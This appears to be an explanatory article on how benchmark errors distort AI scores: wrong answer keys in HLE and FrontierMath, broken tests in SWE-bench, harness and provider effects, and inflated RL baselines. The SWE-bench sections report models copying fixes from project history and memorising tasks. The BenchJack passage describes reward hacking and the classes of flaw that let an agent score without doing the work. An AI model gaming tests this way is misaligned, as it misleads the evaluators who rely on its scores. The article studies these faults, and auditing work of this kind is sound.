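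| Model | All items, original | All items, verified | Revised items, original | Revised items, verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4 | 48.2 | 19.0 | 48.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0 | 46.8 | 20.0 | 50.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4 | 43.3 | 14.4 | 52.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0 | 38.8 | 14.2 | 48.2 |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0 | 38.2 | 14.2 | 48.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9 | 36.4 | 7.9 | 47.5 |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9 | 29.0 | 8.3 | 43.1 |

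Scores rose by about 8 to 12 points overall and by 30 to 40 points on the revised items, though the gains in the paper's text differ by up to a point for some models. For most models, the overall gain is about 0.26 times the gain on revised items, so roughly a quarter of the text-only questions must have had a change that could affect the score.

The errors also made models look more overconfident than they were. On HLE, models state how confident they are in each answer, and evaluators calculate a calibration error from the mismatch between confidence and accuracy. On the revised items, GPT-5.2's calibration error fell from 63 to 28 after the corrections. Much of its apparent overconfidence came from answers that were marked wrong under the faulty version.

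The corrected scores may also be biased. After revision, every model did better on the revised items than on the whole exam. Grok 4.1, for example, scored 43% on the revised items and 29% overall. The unresolved items may have lowered the overall scores. The procedure may also have been best at finding errors in questions that models could solve, because strong disagreement between models and the stored answer drew the reviewers' attention. Models also proposed some of the corrections, so a mistake that many models share could have entered the new key. Human experts made the final decisions, which reduces this risk but does not remove it. Zhai and colleagues work at Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, but Qwen3-Max gained no more than its competitors.

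### How errors pass into other benchmarks

Many benchmarks are modified versions of older ones, and they inherit any error their makers miss. A random subset keeps roughly the original share of flawed items. A translation repeats each wrong answer in every language and may add mistakes in wording. Adding answer options makes it harder to guess correctly but does not fix a wrong key.

Selecting the hardest items can make the problem much worse. In the hospital benchmark, 10 of the 200 stored answers are wrong. Suppose someone builds a harder version from the questions that a strong model fails, and this model solves 80% of the sound ones. It fails 38 of the 190 sound questions and all 10 flawed ones, so flawed items make up 10 of the 48 questions in the new version, or 21% instead of 5%. In general, if f is the flawed share and a is the model's accuracy on sound items, the flawed share of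 the harder version is:

f / (f + (1 − f)(1 − a))

If the model solved 95% of the sound questions, the flawed share would rise to 51%. HLE accepted only questions that leading models had failed. This probably contributed to its high error rate, because a question with a wrong stored answer easily passes such a filter.

Errors in MMLU can carry over into benchmarks built from it. Hendrycks and colleagues released MMLU in 2020 with multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, many of them from practice exams. In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema and colleagues rechecked 5,700 questions and estimated that 6.5% of the benchmark contained errors. Among the virology questions they examined, the rate was 57%. MMLU-Pro, released in 2024, took more than half of its roughly 12,000 questions from MMLU. It excludes questions that most of a group of smaller models could answer, which tends to raise the proportion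 of errors, but experts also reviewed the remaining questions. Global-MMLU extended the original to 42 languages. A wrong answer that survived in all of these versions would affect scores on two English tests and in dozens of languages.

Composite indexes usually dilute such errors. In a plain average of ten benchmarks, a 20-point error on one benchmark changes the index by two points. But if the index includes both a benchmark and a version derived from it, a flawed item that they share counts twice.

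The Epoch Capabilities Index uses a more elaborate method. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks by fitting a logistic curve to the scores on each, which gives the expected score of a model with a certain overall ability. Such a curve has the form:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

Here C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and s is the steepness of the curve. If errors lower every model's score, a higher D in the fit can account for much of the drop. But a basic logistic curve rises towards 100%, so it can't properly describe a benchmark on which errors limit even a perfect model to 57%.

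Mixing scores from different versions of a benchmark would do more harm. On a logistic curve, a score of 50% means that C − D is 0, while 82.5% means that it is 1.55/s. If someone entered GPT-5.4 Pro's old score of 50% in a column of new scores, the model would look weaker by 1.55/s on that benchmark, even though it had not changed.

### Do rankings survive?

A common defence of imperfect benchmarks is that they still rank models correctly. According to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), the computer scientist Moritz Hardt considers benchmarks broken but fixable, and has studied why they have driven progress despite their faults. Part of his explanation, which he develops in other work, is that rankings are much more stable than scores. When Recht and colleagues built a new ImageNet test set in 2019, accuracies fell by more than ten points,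 but the order of the models hardly changed.

Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Don't Label Twice*, take the argument further for yes-or-no questions. Suppose a share p of the stored answers is wrong, and the errors have nothing to do with which questions a model gets right. A model with a true accuracy of a then gets credit for its right answers on sound items and its wrong answers on flawed ones:

observed accuracy = (1 − p)a + p(1 − a) = p + (1 − 2p)a

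If a fraction p of the answers in a key are wrong, the measured gap between two models is 1 − 2p times the true gap. The same model stays ahead as long as fewer than half the answers are wrong. With 10% wrong, a true gap of ten points appears as eight.

An evaluator who mainly wants to know which model is better may therefore do better to collect more questions than to check each answer repeatedly. If three people label every item and the majority decides, the label error rate falls from 10% to 2.8%, and the observed gap between the models' scores is 94.4% of the true gap. The same effort could produce three times as many items with one label each. The observed gap would then be only 80% of the true one, but information about the gap grows with the number of items times the square of that percentage. The larger test is therefore about twice as informative, at 3 × 0.8² = 1.92 compared with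 0.944² = 0.89 for triple labelling.

The audits partly support this defence. The seven models ranked in the same order on the full HLE set before and after verification, except that Claude Opus 4.5 and Qwen3-Max were tied before and 0.6 points apart afterwards. Epoch also found similar rankings on both versions of FrontierMath.

The errors in HLE affected some models' scores more than others. Claude Opus 4.6 originally got credit for 20% of the items that were later revised and DeepSeek-V3.2 for 8%, but on the corrected versions they were less than three points apart. GPT-5.2 moved from third place to first on these items, and DeepSeek-V3.2 overtook Grok 4.1. Across the full set, Gemini 3 Pro's lead over GPT-5.2 fell from 7.1 points to 4.9. If both models had got equal credit on the flawed items, the corrections should have widened that lead.

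Several things could explain the unequal credit. Some models may have guessed the intended meaning of unclearly worded questions. Some may also have learned the stored answers during training, since HLE's questions are public. The published accuracies aren't enough to tell these explanations apart. Zhai and colleagues warn that flawed items can favour some families of models, and cite the MMLU audit by Gema and colleagues among the evidence that errors can affect rankings.

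Errors in FrontierMath's answer key could have favoured OpenAI's models, because OpenAI could see many of the answers. It had the solutions to 28 of the 48 private problems in Tier 4. If its models had memorised wrong answers, they should have done better on those 28 than on the rest. Epoch AI found that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of them and 55% of the 20 problems held back from OpenAI. In Tiers 1–3, it did better on the problems whose solutions OpenAI had, solving 52% of them and 42% of the others. Neither difference was statistically significant, so there is no clear sign that access to the answers distorted the ranking, but the samples are too small to rule it out.

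The order of models with close scores is unreliable. On the old Tier 4, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 18 problems and GPT-5.5 solved 17. On the new version, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 24 and GPT-5.5 about 31. The old difference of one problem was too small to show which model was better, so this reversal is compatible with Epoch's statement that rankings stayed similar.

Hardt's argument is strongest for its original purpose, choosing the better of two methods. The models kept their order on HLE, but anyone who used the original scores to judge how close AI was to expert knowledge was wrong by about ten points.

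### Freezing or correcting a benchmark

When the makers of a benchmark learn of an error, they can leave it in place, which keeps new scores comparable with published ones. They can also correct it, which makes new scores more accurate but less comparable.

Freezing a benchmark that contains errors becomes harder to defend as models improve. Errors affected 43% of the problems in Tiers 1–3 of FrontierMath, so a perfect model would have scored little more than 57% on the old version. GPT-5.5 Pro had already reached 52.4%. The scores would soon have stopped tracking progress, and tracking progress is the main reason to freeze a benchmark.

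Epoch AI kept the old results online under a clear label and published the new ones separately. To restore comparability, it also retested "a selection of notable models" on the new version, according to the announcement reproduced in Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. The new results still have gaps. For example, Gemini 3 Pro scored 38% on Tiers 1–3 and 19% on Tier 4 in the old version, but Epoch AI lists no Tier 4 score for it in the new one.

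How much of the record an evaluator can repair depends on what was wrong and what the evaluator saved:

| What changes | How to update an old score | Possible for a model that no longer runs? |
|---|---|---|
| Stored answer or grading script | Grade the saved answers again | Yes, if someone kept the answers |
| Removal of an item | Recalculate the score without it | Yes, if someone kept the results for each item |
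| Wording of a question | Run the model on the new wording | No |
| Harness settings | Run the whole benchmark again | No |

Developers regularly withdraw old models, so the last two kinds of change can permanently exclude a model from later comparisons. Saving every answer costs little and makes the first two repairs possible. In January 2026, Epoch AI regraded saved answers to the problem with the faulty script. For the problem with the mistaken wording, it had to run models again, and it reran only those that had scored above 10% on Tier 4. This was a sensible way to save money, since weaker models had little chance of solving the problem, but it gave those models no opportunity to gain the point, which is worth 2.1 percentage points on a set of 48 problems.

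Version numbers help only if they appear with the scores and readers know what they cover. Between November 2025 and January 2026, FrontierMath went from version 1.1.0 to 1.1.4. Version 1.1.0 gave models ten times as many tokens (the units of text they process), 1.1.1 allowed a few failed samples in a run, 1.1.2 and 1.1.3 upgraded the testing software, and 1.1.4 corrected questions. The same numbering covered changes to both the testing setup and the questions. Separate version numbers for each would make it easier to see which scores can be compared.

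Outside trackers can add to the confusion by showing outdated information after a benchmark is corrected. In August 2026, Our World in Data, which republishes FrontierMath results, still described the old set of 350 problems. LLM Reference, a site that collects benchmark scores, ranked GPT-5.5 Pro's old Tier 4 score of 39.6% in the same list as new scores, just below Qwen3.8-Max's 46.3%. Both percentages correspond to 19 solved problems, out of 48 in the old version and 41 in the new. The ordinary GPT-5.5 had reached about 75% on the new version, so the list almost certainly ranks GPT-5.5 Pro far too low.

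The same mistake is easy to make with HLE, because its verified version comes from a different team and has a similar name. Comparing GPT-5.2's verified score of 43.3% with Gemini 3 Pro's original score of 40.4% would put GPT-5.2 ahead, although Gemini 3 Pro scores higher on both versions.

If evaluators can no longer run a model, they can still compare scores on only the unchanged items, provided that someone saved the results for each item. These scores are less precise because they cover fewer items. In Tiers 1–3 of FrontierMath, at least 162 private problems are unchanged, and a score of 50% on 162 problems has a standard error of 3.9 points, compared with 3.0 on all 285. In Tier 4, as few as 29 are unchanged, which would raise the standard error to more than nine points.

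## How do shared test environments, hidden tests and harnesses distort scores?

Many benchmarks for coding agents use hidden tests instead of an answer key. A model changes a real program, and software tests it has not seen determine whether the change works. A faulty test or environment can distort scores as much as a wrong answer in an answer key, and it affects every model run on the benchmark.

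### How a coding task works

SWE-bench, released in 2023, takes its tasks from open-source programs on GitHub, a site where programmers develop software together. One person reports a problem, called an issue, and another submits a change to the code that fixes it, usually with new tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains how this becomes a test for a model:

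1. The makers of the benchmark choose an issue that programmers have already fixed and restore the code to its state before the fix.
2. They put the code in a container, an isolated environment with the right version of the programming language and the libraries that the program needs.
3. The harness gives the model the text of the issue and tools for reading and changing files. The model doesn't see the tests.
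4. The model submits a patch, which is a set of changes to the code.
5. The scorer applies the patch and runs two groups of tests. One group failed on the old code and should pass if the patch fixes the issue. The other group passed already and checks that the patch has not broken anything else. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

The fixture can go wrong in several places:

| Fault | Effect on the score |
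|---|---|
| Tests are too strict | A correct patch fails |
| Tests are too weak | An incomplete patch passes |
| Files are missing or tools don't work | No patch passes, or the evaluator drops the task |
| The project history contains the fix | A model can copy the answer |

Strict tests are common because programmers wrote them to check one particular fix, not every fix that would work. In one SWE-bench task, the hidden tests use a function called `get_annotation` that the issue never mentions, so a working patch fails unless the model happens to choose the same name. Another task describes one fault in a mathematical function, but the original fix dealt with three faults and the tests cover them all. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* mentions a task in a later benchmark whose description called for one space where the hidden test expected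 two.

Evaluators often leave out tasks that won't run on their systems. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI tested o3 and o4-mini on only 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a revised version of SWE-bench, because of infrastructure problems. Epoch AI's own runs use 484, according to its *SWE-bench Verified* page. A model that scores 70% on 477 tasks could score anywhere from 66.8% to 71.4% on all 500, depending on how it would have done on the missing 23.

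An answer left in the project history helps only the models that look for it. The coding model IQuest-Coder beat much larger competitors on SWE-bench, but The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports that its test environment included later versions of the code, with the fixes. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model copied roughly a quarter of its correct answers. Without those answers, its claimed score of 81.4% would fall to about 61%, although it might have solved some of those tasks without copying. Epoch AI deletes the later history before it runs the benchmark.

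### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to remove such faults. Three experts independently reviewed each of 1,699 tasks from the original benchmark, and OpenAI kept 500. Developers then widely used SWE-bench Verified to report progress. By February 2026 the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks caused the remaining failures.

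The audit covered the 138 tasks that o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. They found serious faults in 82 of the tasks (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required specific implementation details. In another 26, the tests checked for functions that the description did not mention, and the remaining 7 tasks had other problems.

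OpenAI audited only tasks that a strong model often failed, so the 59.4% figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of the 500 tasks. If no model could pass them, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, less than three points above the record at the time, which would explain much of the apparent slowdown.

OpenAI audited only tasks that o3 did not solve consistently. Weak tests make a task easier to pass, so the audit would have missed many tasks that had them. Wang and colleagues describe the audit as having found tests that incorrect solutions could pass, but it mainly found tests that rejected correct solutions.

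Some models passed tasks that should have been nearly impossible. GPT-5.2 solved 31 of these tasks, which added 6.2 percentage points to its score on a 500-task benchmark, about as much as the record had risen in six months. One of the 31 tasks, from the web framework Django, required a parameter that the issue did not ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the parameter and roughly which version of Django had introduced it.

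OpenAI looked for more cases by having GPT-5 question three models about every task for up to 15 turns. All three, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. OpenAI concluded that higher scores increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark in training. The examples show that each model had seen some of the tasks, but OpenAI did not estimate how much of the six-point rise this explains. Memorization matters most on tasks with overly strict tests, because a model that has memorized the original code can use the exact names the tests require and outscore a model that is better at programming but has not seen the fix.

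### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark from Scale AI with 731 public tasks. According to Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*, engineers build the environments by hand, and experts rewrite each issue as a problem statement with a list of requirements and check that the tests are relevant and stable. The best score on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

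Later in 2026, OpenAI audited this benchmark too, and withdrew its recommendation. As OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains, an automated filter first read the instructions, the tests and several models' attempts for each task. It flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. Two separate reviews then covered the flagged tasks:

- AI agents based on Codex, OpenAI's coding product, investigated each task several times. They could run the tests and inspect the code. A researcher read their summaries and made the final decision, which left 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the 731).
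- Five trained software engineers reviewed each task. They formed their own opinion from the description, the tests and the original fix before they saw the filter's analysis. They identified 249 broken tasks (34.1%).

The engineers' judgments overlapped with the agents' categories in 74% of the cases the agents had flagged. They differed most on weak tests, which the engineers named as the most common fault in 9.4% of the benchmark and the agents in 4.1%. OpenAI's final estimate was that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Both reviews started from the same filter, so neither could find faults in the other 445 tasks, and their agreement is little evidence of how many broken tasks the filter missed.

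The best score, 80.3%, is surprisingly high for a benchmark with so many broken tasks. If no model could pass those tasks, a perfect model would score between 65.9% and 72.6%, depending on which count is right. The leading model must therefore have passed at least 28% to 42% of the broken tasks, even if it solved every sound one. Weak tests can't explain all of this, because a model that passed every sound task and every task with weak tests would score only 75% by the engineers' count and 77% by the agents'. The leading model must also have passed some tasks with overly strict tests or incomplete or misleading descriptions. It could have done so by guessing what the tests required, remembering the original code, or finding that code in the project history.

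Datacurve, which has a competing benchmark, DeepSWE, measured the error rates of SWE-Bench Pro's tests and its own. According to VentureBeat, it took 30 random tasks from each benchmark in May 2026, ran ten model configurations three times on each task, and had an AI judge decide whether each patch solved the problem. SWE-Bench Pro's tests passed 8.5% of the wrong solutions and failed 24% of the correct ones. For DeepSWE, the rates were 0.3% and 1.1%.

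SWE-Bench Pro's error rates can't be the same for every model, because a perfect model would then score only 76%. If they were the same, they would shrink the gap between any two models to 67.5% of its true size, so a 20-point lead would appear as 13.5 points. Datacurve had a commercial interest in the result and used a small sample, but OpenAI's audit supports Datacurve's main finding that the tests often reject correct solutions.

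### What changed when an index replaced SWE-Bench Pro

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, used a subset of SWE-Bench Pro in its Coding Agent Index, which also covered command-line work and questions about code. In June 2026 it replaced the subset with DeepSWE because some models had copied solutions from the project history. The Decoder reports that after the change, Codex with GPT-5.5 rose from 65 to 76 points and overtook Claude Code with Opus 4.8, which had 73. Claude Code with Fable 5 took first place with 77.

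Replacing one of the index's three components, the SWE-Bench Pro subset, with DeepSWE changed the order at the top. Codex had scored only 31 on the SWE-Bench Pro subset, compared with 64 to 84 on the other tests. If the index weighted its components equally then, as it does now, the 11-point rise in Codex's average means it scored about 33 points higher on DeepSWE than on the old component.

The 33 points don't measure how much SWE-Bench Pro disadvantaged Codex, because the two benchmarks contain different tasks. Some competitors may have gained by copying answers, or the hidden tests may have rejected more of Codex's correct patches. DeepSWE's tasks may also suit Codex better. An evaluator could separate these explanations by running the same agents on the old tasks with corrected tests and later commits removed from the repository history.

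Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology* lists seven updates to the index between June and November 2026, including the replacement of DeepSWE in October. All three original components have been changed or replaced, so index scores from June and November are not comparable. For one recent update, Artificial Analysis regraded the saved output of earlier runs. It also checks for copied solutions and gives them a score of zero.

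### Faults that affect every task

A fault in the scoring system can distort results across a whole benchmark, while a strict test usually affects only one task. In May 2026, Wang and colleagues introduced BenchJack, an automated auditor that searches a benchmark's code for ways to get a high score without doing the tasks. Models sometimes use such shortcuts, which is called reward hacking. BenchJack directs a coding agent to map how the benchmark runs and scores tasks, look for known kinds of flaws, and confirm them by trying to raise the score through the official evaluation procedure.

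They applied it to ten popular benchmarks with more than 8,600 tasks in total, covering programming, web browsing, the use of desktop computers and other work. It found 219 distinct flaws in eight classes. Most affected either a single task or every task in a benchmark. On nine of the ten benchmarks, BenchJack obtained a nearly perfect score without solving anything. The table shows how many benchmarks had each class as a main flaw, and four benchmarks had two main flaws:

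| Class of flaw | Meaning | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation failure | The agent and the scorer share an environment | 4 |
| Trust in untrusted output | The scorer relies on results that the agent could have changed | 4 |
| Answers shipped with the test | The agent can reach the reference solution | 2 |
| Remote code execution | The scorer runs content that the agent controls | 2 |
| Weak string matching | An answer gets credit for containing certain text | 1 |
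| Gaps in evaluation logic | The scoring code doesn't check what it should | 1 |
| Manipulation of an AI judge | The agent's output can influence the judge | 0 |
| Excessive permissions | The agent has more access than it needs | 0 |

The number of flaws is a poor measure of the damage they can do. Isolation failures were relatively rare, but a single one could expose every task in a benchmark. Gaps in evaluation logic were more common and usually had to be exploited task by task.

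BenchJack's perfect scores show how far a model could inflate its result, but they don't measure inflation in published results. Its agent was deliberately looking for flaws, while a model in an ordinary evaluation is given a task to complete. Models do sometimes exploit such flaws, though. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites a test of GPT-5.4 in which the estimated length of task the model could complete fell from about 13 hours to about 6 once human reviewers stopped counting reward hacking as success.

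Wang and colleagues also tested whether patches help by having a second coding agent repair each benchmark and then running BenchJack on it again. The repairs stopped almost all the original exploits, but new ones often replaced them. One round of repairs cut the share of exploitable tasks by more than half on only four benchmarks: AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-Bench Pro. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench remained highly exploitable. After up to three rounds, the share was below 10% on all four repairable benchmarks and zero on WebArena and OSWorld.

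Benchmarks that kept the agent and the scorer well separated were the easiest to repair. If both run in the same process, blocking one method of interference leaves others available, so the makers have to redesign the benchmark. Even a result of zero means only that BenchJack found no further exploit, and another auditor might. SWE-Bench Pro also shows that security is only part of validity, since overly strict tests can still reject correct solutions after a patch prevents cheating.

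### How much the harness and the API provider matter

Even with perfect tests, a coding score depends on the harness. On SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI found that switching the harness changed GPT-5's score by up to 11 percentage points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. With 500 tasks, a score around 65% has a standard error of about two points, so chance is unlikely to explain differences that large. The effect doesn't fully cancel when the two models are compared, because the harness affects them to different degrees.

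The harness matters less when a model only has to answer questions. Epoch AI compared four software libraries that run GPQA-Diamond, the set of 198 science questions, and found that they used different prompts and default temperatures (temperature controls how random a model's answers are). It then tried various prompts and temperatures with gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI. Average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, but the differences were not statistically significant.

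Another source of error is the API provider, the company that runs the model and lets evaluators send it requests over the internet. Developers usually run their own models, but many companies run open ones. Epoch AI tested several open models through different providers and kept everything else the same. According to The Decoder, GLM-4.6 scored about 80% on GPQA-Diamond with the best providers and less than 40% with the worst.

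Some providers returned empty or incomplete answers, refused requests when there were too many, or allowed shorter answers than they advertised. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers, did not send Amazon Bedrock the correct setting for how much gpt-oss should reason, so the model performed the same at all three reasoning levels. These problems were more common with newer models, which evaluators are in the greatest hurry to test.

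The gap for GLM-4.6 probably exaggerates the error in careful evaluations, because Epoch AI counted requests that still failed after three retries as wrong answers. In the scores it normally publishes, it makes sure that no such errors remain, with rare exceptions. But an empty answer looks like a wrong one unless somebody examines the output, and several evaluators using the same provider can get the same low score.

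The format of the requests can also affect scores. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reported that scores on tau-bench, a test of customer service agents, differed by 23 percentage points between its own interface and the standard one. A shared interface saves evaluators work, but it may leave out something a particular model needs.

### METR's comparison of two frameworks

METR, a research group that measures what AI agents can do on their own, ran a proper bridge run when it changed its testing software. It had used Vivaria, which it developed itself in 2023, and moved to Inspect, the open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute. It tested five models on the same tasks in both and estimated a time horizon for each. This is the length of task, measured by how long people need, that a model is expected to complete half the time. The table gives the estimates in minutes, with 95% confidence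 intervals in brackets:

| Model | Vivaria | Inspect | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 (4.2–18.1) | 6.0 (2.8–12.4) | −35% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (29–94) | 59 (27–114) | +5% |
| o3 | 94 (49–171) | 78 (39–150) | −17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 (56–247) | 164 (71–437) | +34% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (104–1,285) | 270 (106–1,258) | −7% |

The models ranked in the same order on Vivaria and Inspect, but some of the gaps between them differed considerably. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was 1.3 times as long as o3's on Vivaria and 2.1 times as long on Inspect.

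All of the confidence intervals overlap, but this is a weak test of whether the framework matters, because the intervals include uncertainty from the choice of tasks, and here the tasks were the same. METR therefore compared each model's scores task by task with a paired t-test, which controls for differences in task difficulty. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better on Vivaria. METR reported no significant difference for the other three models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose time horizon had risen by a third.

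METR also looked for individual tasks on which the framework made a difference. The average score was higher on Vivaria for 51 tasks and higher on Inspect for 31, but only three tasks showed a significant difference. With about 170 tasks and a 5% significance level, chance alone would produce eight or nine on average. However, the tests used only five models, so they could easily have missed real differences.

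METR's explanation is that GPT-4o and o3 were somewhat sensitive to the harness, including its prompts, and that Vivaria's version suited them slightly better. They were the only OpenAI models in the comparison; the other three were Anthropic's. Five models are too few to show whether the developer matters, but a harness may not affect all developers' models equally.

METR also ran three of the models in both frameworks on its revised set of tasks, and the time horizons were almost identical: 6 and 5 minutes for GPT-4o, 56 and 57 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 116 and 119 for o3. METR attributes most of the changes in its published estimates to the new tasks and to random variation, and this comparison strongly supports that explanation. Without it, nobody could have separated the effect of the new framework from that of the new tasks.

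### The case for and against a common harness

Evaluators comparing models have good reason to use the same harness for all of them. If each developer uses its own, a difference in scores may come from better tools instead of a better model. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* cites fair comparison as the reason for testing all models with one set-up. Epoch AI says that adapting the harness to each model risks tuning it to the benchmark. A simple shared harness is also easier for others to reproduce than a commercial product that changes every few weeks.

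The objection to a shared harness is that it can affect models differently. Epoch AI considers a standard harness usually good enough for comparing models, but thinks measuring the best that AI can do requires leading products such as Claude Code. People who use a model for programming will often have such tools, so a low score on a basic shared harness may be a poor estimate of what the model can do in practice, even if the result is fair under the comparison's rules.

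In OpenAI's tests of hacking ability in simulated networks, GPT-5.5 did better when the harness used compaction, which condenses earlier steps so that the model can keep the important information during a long task. A harness without this feature would understate what the model can do. A low token limit can also understate ability. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest limit.

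OpenAI's playbook resolves part of the disagreement by matching the harness to the claim:

| Claim | Suitable harness |
|---|---|
| A model can do a certain kind of task | The strongest realistic set-up, with the tools and budget that a capable user would have |
| One model is better than another | One shared harness, or a set of standard harnesses chosen in advance, with the same tasks, scoring and budget |
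| A model's safeguards withstand attack | A set-up that produces the strongest realistic attack by the kind of attacker in question |

The same score can support one claim and not another. If a model fails a task with a basic shared harness, the result may be useful for ranking it but is weak evidence that it cannot do the task. Success with a harness built specially for the model is good evidence of ability, but doesn't show that the model is better than a competitor without such help. OpenAI advises evaluators to call a result a lower bound if performance is still improving with a larger budget.

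Its suggestion that evaluators could use Codex as the shared harness for comparing coding agents is more questionable. Codex's command-line version is open source, so anyone can inspect it. But OpenAI develops it alongside its own models, which may therefore benefit more from it than a competitor's would.

A set of harnesses chosen in advance, which the playbook also permits, would be fairer. Evaluators could run every model with a basic harness and with the main products of several developers, and publish all the scores. This costs more, but if one model leads with every harness, the choice of harness cannot explain its lead. If the ranking changes from one harness to another, readers can see which tools each model needs to do well.

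## Can a score be compared with a reference score taken from earlier work?

The developer of Model A compared the model's 58% on the hospital benchmark with the 41% an older report gave for its previous model. If the new report used a better harness than the older one, and the previous model would score 50% with that harness, the real improvement is 8 points, not 17.

A comparison with an earlier model can go wrong in three ways:

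| Fault | Example | Does running the baseline again help? |
|---|---|---|
| The score comes from a report with another set-up | The 41% comes from a basic harness | Yes |
| The evaluator ran the baseline badly | A token limit cut off the older model's answers | Only if the new run is better |
| The baseline model had already seen the test | The older model learned the stored answers in training | No |

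### Seven papers on reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, and training strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. For mathematics problems, the reward usually depends on whether the final answer matches a stored one. Several widely read papers in 2025 reported large gains from training on a single problem, or from rewards unrelated to correctness.

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers of this kind in *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims* (2025). They compared each paper's score for its starting model with a reference score, taken either from the model's official release or from the standardised tests in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* by Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025). In most of the papers, the starting model's score was far too low. In quite a few, the trained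 model's score was lower than the starting model's reference score.

One of the seven, *Spurious Rewards*, used Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba. It gave the starting model about 49% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, whereas Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 64.3%. The table adds each claimed gain to the 49% and compares the result with the higher baseline:

| Reward during training | Claimed gain | Implied final score | Lead over 64.3% |
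|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 28.8 | 77.8% | 13.5 |
| Majority vote among the model's own answers | 26.5 | 75.5% | 11.2 |
| Incorrect answers | 24.6 | 73.6% | 9.3 |
| One training example | 24.4 | 73.4% | 9.1 |
| Random | 21.4 | 70.4% | 6.1 |
| Answer format only | 16.4 | 65.4% | 1.1 |

The differences between the rewards don't depend on the baseline, so rewarding correct answers still beats random rewards by 7.4 points. But the baseline does affect the paper's most surprising claim, that random rewards work nearly as well as correct ones. Random rewards produce 74% of the gain from rewarding correct answers with the low baseline, but 45% with the higher one.

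*Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), another of the seven papers, reported that training on one problem raised a smaller Qwen model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, from 36.0% to 73.6% on MATH-500. Hochlehnert's team measured 51.7% for the same starting model, which would reduce the gain from 37.6 points to 21.9. The paper also reported that the model's average across six mathematics benchmarks rose from 17.6% to 35.7%. The standardised scores average 25.0% for the starting model and 36.3% for Alibaba's instruction-tuned version, slightly more than the 35.7% reported for the model trained on one problem.

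The way Wang, Yang and colleagues chose the final score also favoured the trained model. They saved a copy every 20 training steps, for up to 2,000 steps, and reported the one with the best average on the six test benchmarks. The trained model therefore had up to 100 chances to score well by luck, while the starting model had one. They acknowledge that for some training examples, most of the improvement may come from the model learning to present its answers in the right format.

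Baobao Algorithm Notes, in *Do Recent LLM‑RL Papers Overstate Their Gains?*, summarises the criticism of all seven papers and describes two in which the trained model failed to beat a properly run baseline. In *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, the starting model lost credit on school mathematics problems because it did not follow the required answer format. With the usual format, it scored higher than the trained model. In *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, the trained model did not beat its starting model's official score. The summary is not fully reliable, because it suggests a temperature of 0.1 for the one-example paper, which used 0 for some benchmarks and 0.6 for others.

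Some official scores also came from prompts that included a few solved examples, which made the test easier. Chandak and colleagues concede that comparing these scores with those of trained models given no examples is not entirely fair to the trained models. They argue that training that really improves reasoning should still raise scores more than a few examples do, which is reasonable if the claim is about new abilities.

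### Would a better set-up raise both scores?

The analysis has a weakness of its own. It takes the starting model's score from one set-up and the trained model's score from another, which is the first fault in the table above. In the online discussion, a reader objected that a better set-up might add the same 15 points to both models and leave the gain unchanged. Testing this requires four scores, and one of them is missing:

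| Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 | Set-up in *Spurious Rewards* | Standardised set-up |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | about 49% | 64.3% |
| After training with random rewards | about 70% | not measured |

The gain would still be about 21 points if the standardised set-up also raised the trained model's score by 15 points, but about 6 if it did not help the trained model at all.

The three critics agreed that testing all the models in one set-up would be ideal, but replied that, as far as they knew, the papers' trained models had not been released. They accepted the reader's more modest conclusion that the papers don't provide enough evidence for their claims. However, Wang, Yang and colleagues describe their model as open source, so a full test of at least that paper should be possible. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar, 2026) describes the critics'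 analysis as an attempt to replicate the seven papers, but the analysis only compared published scores.

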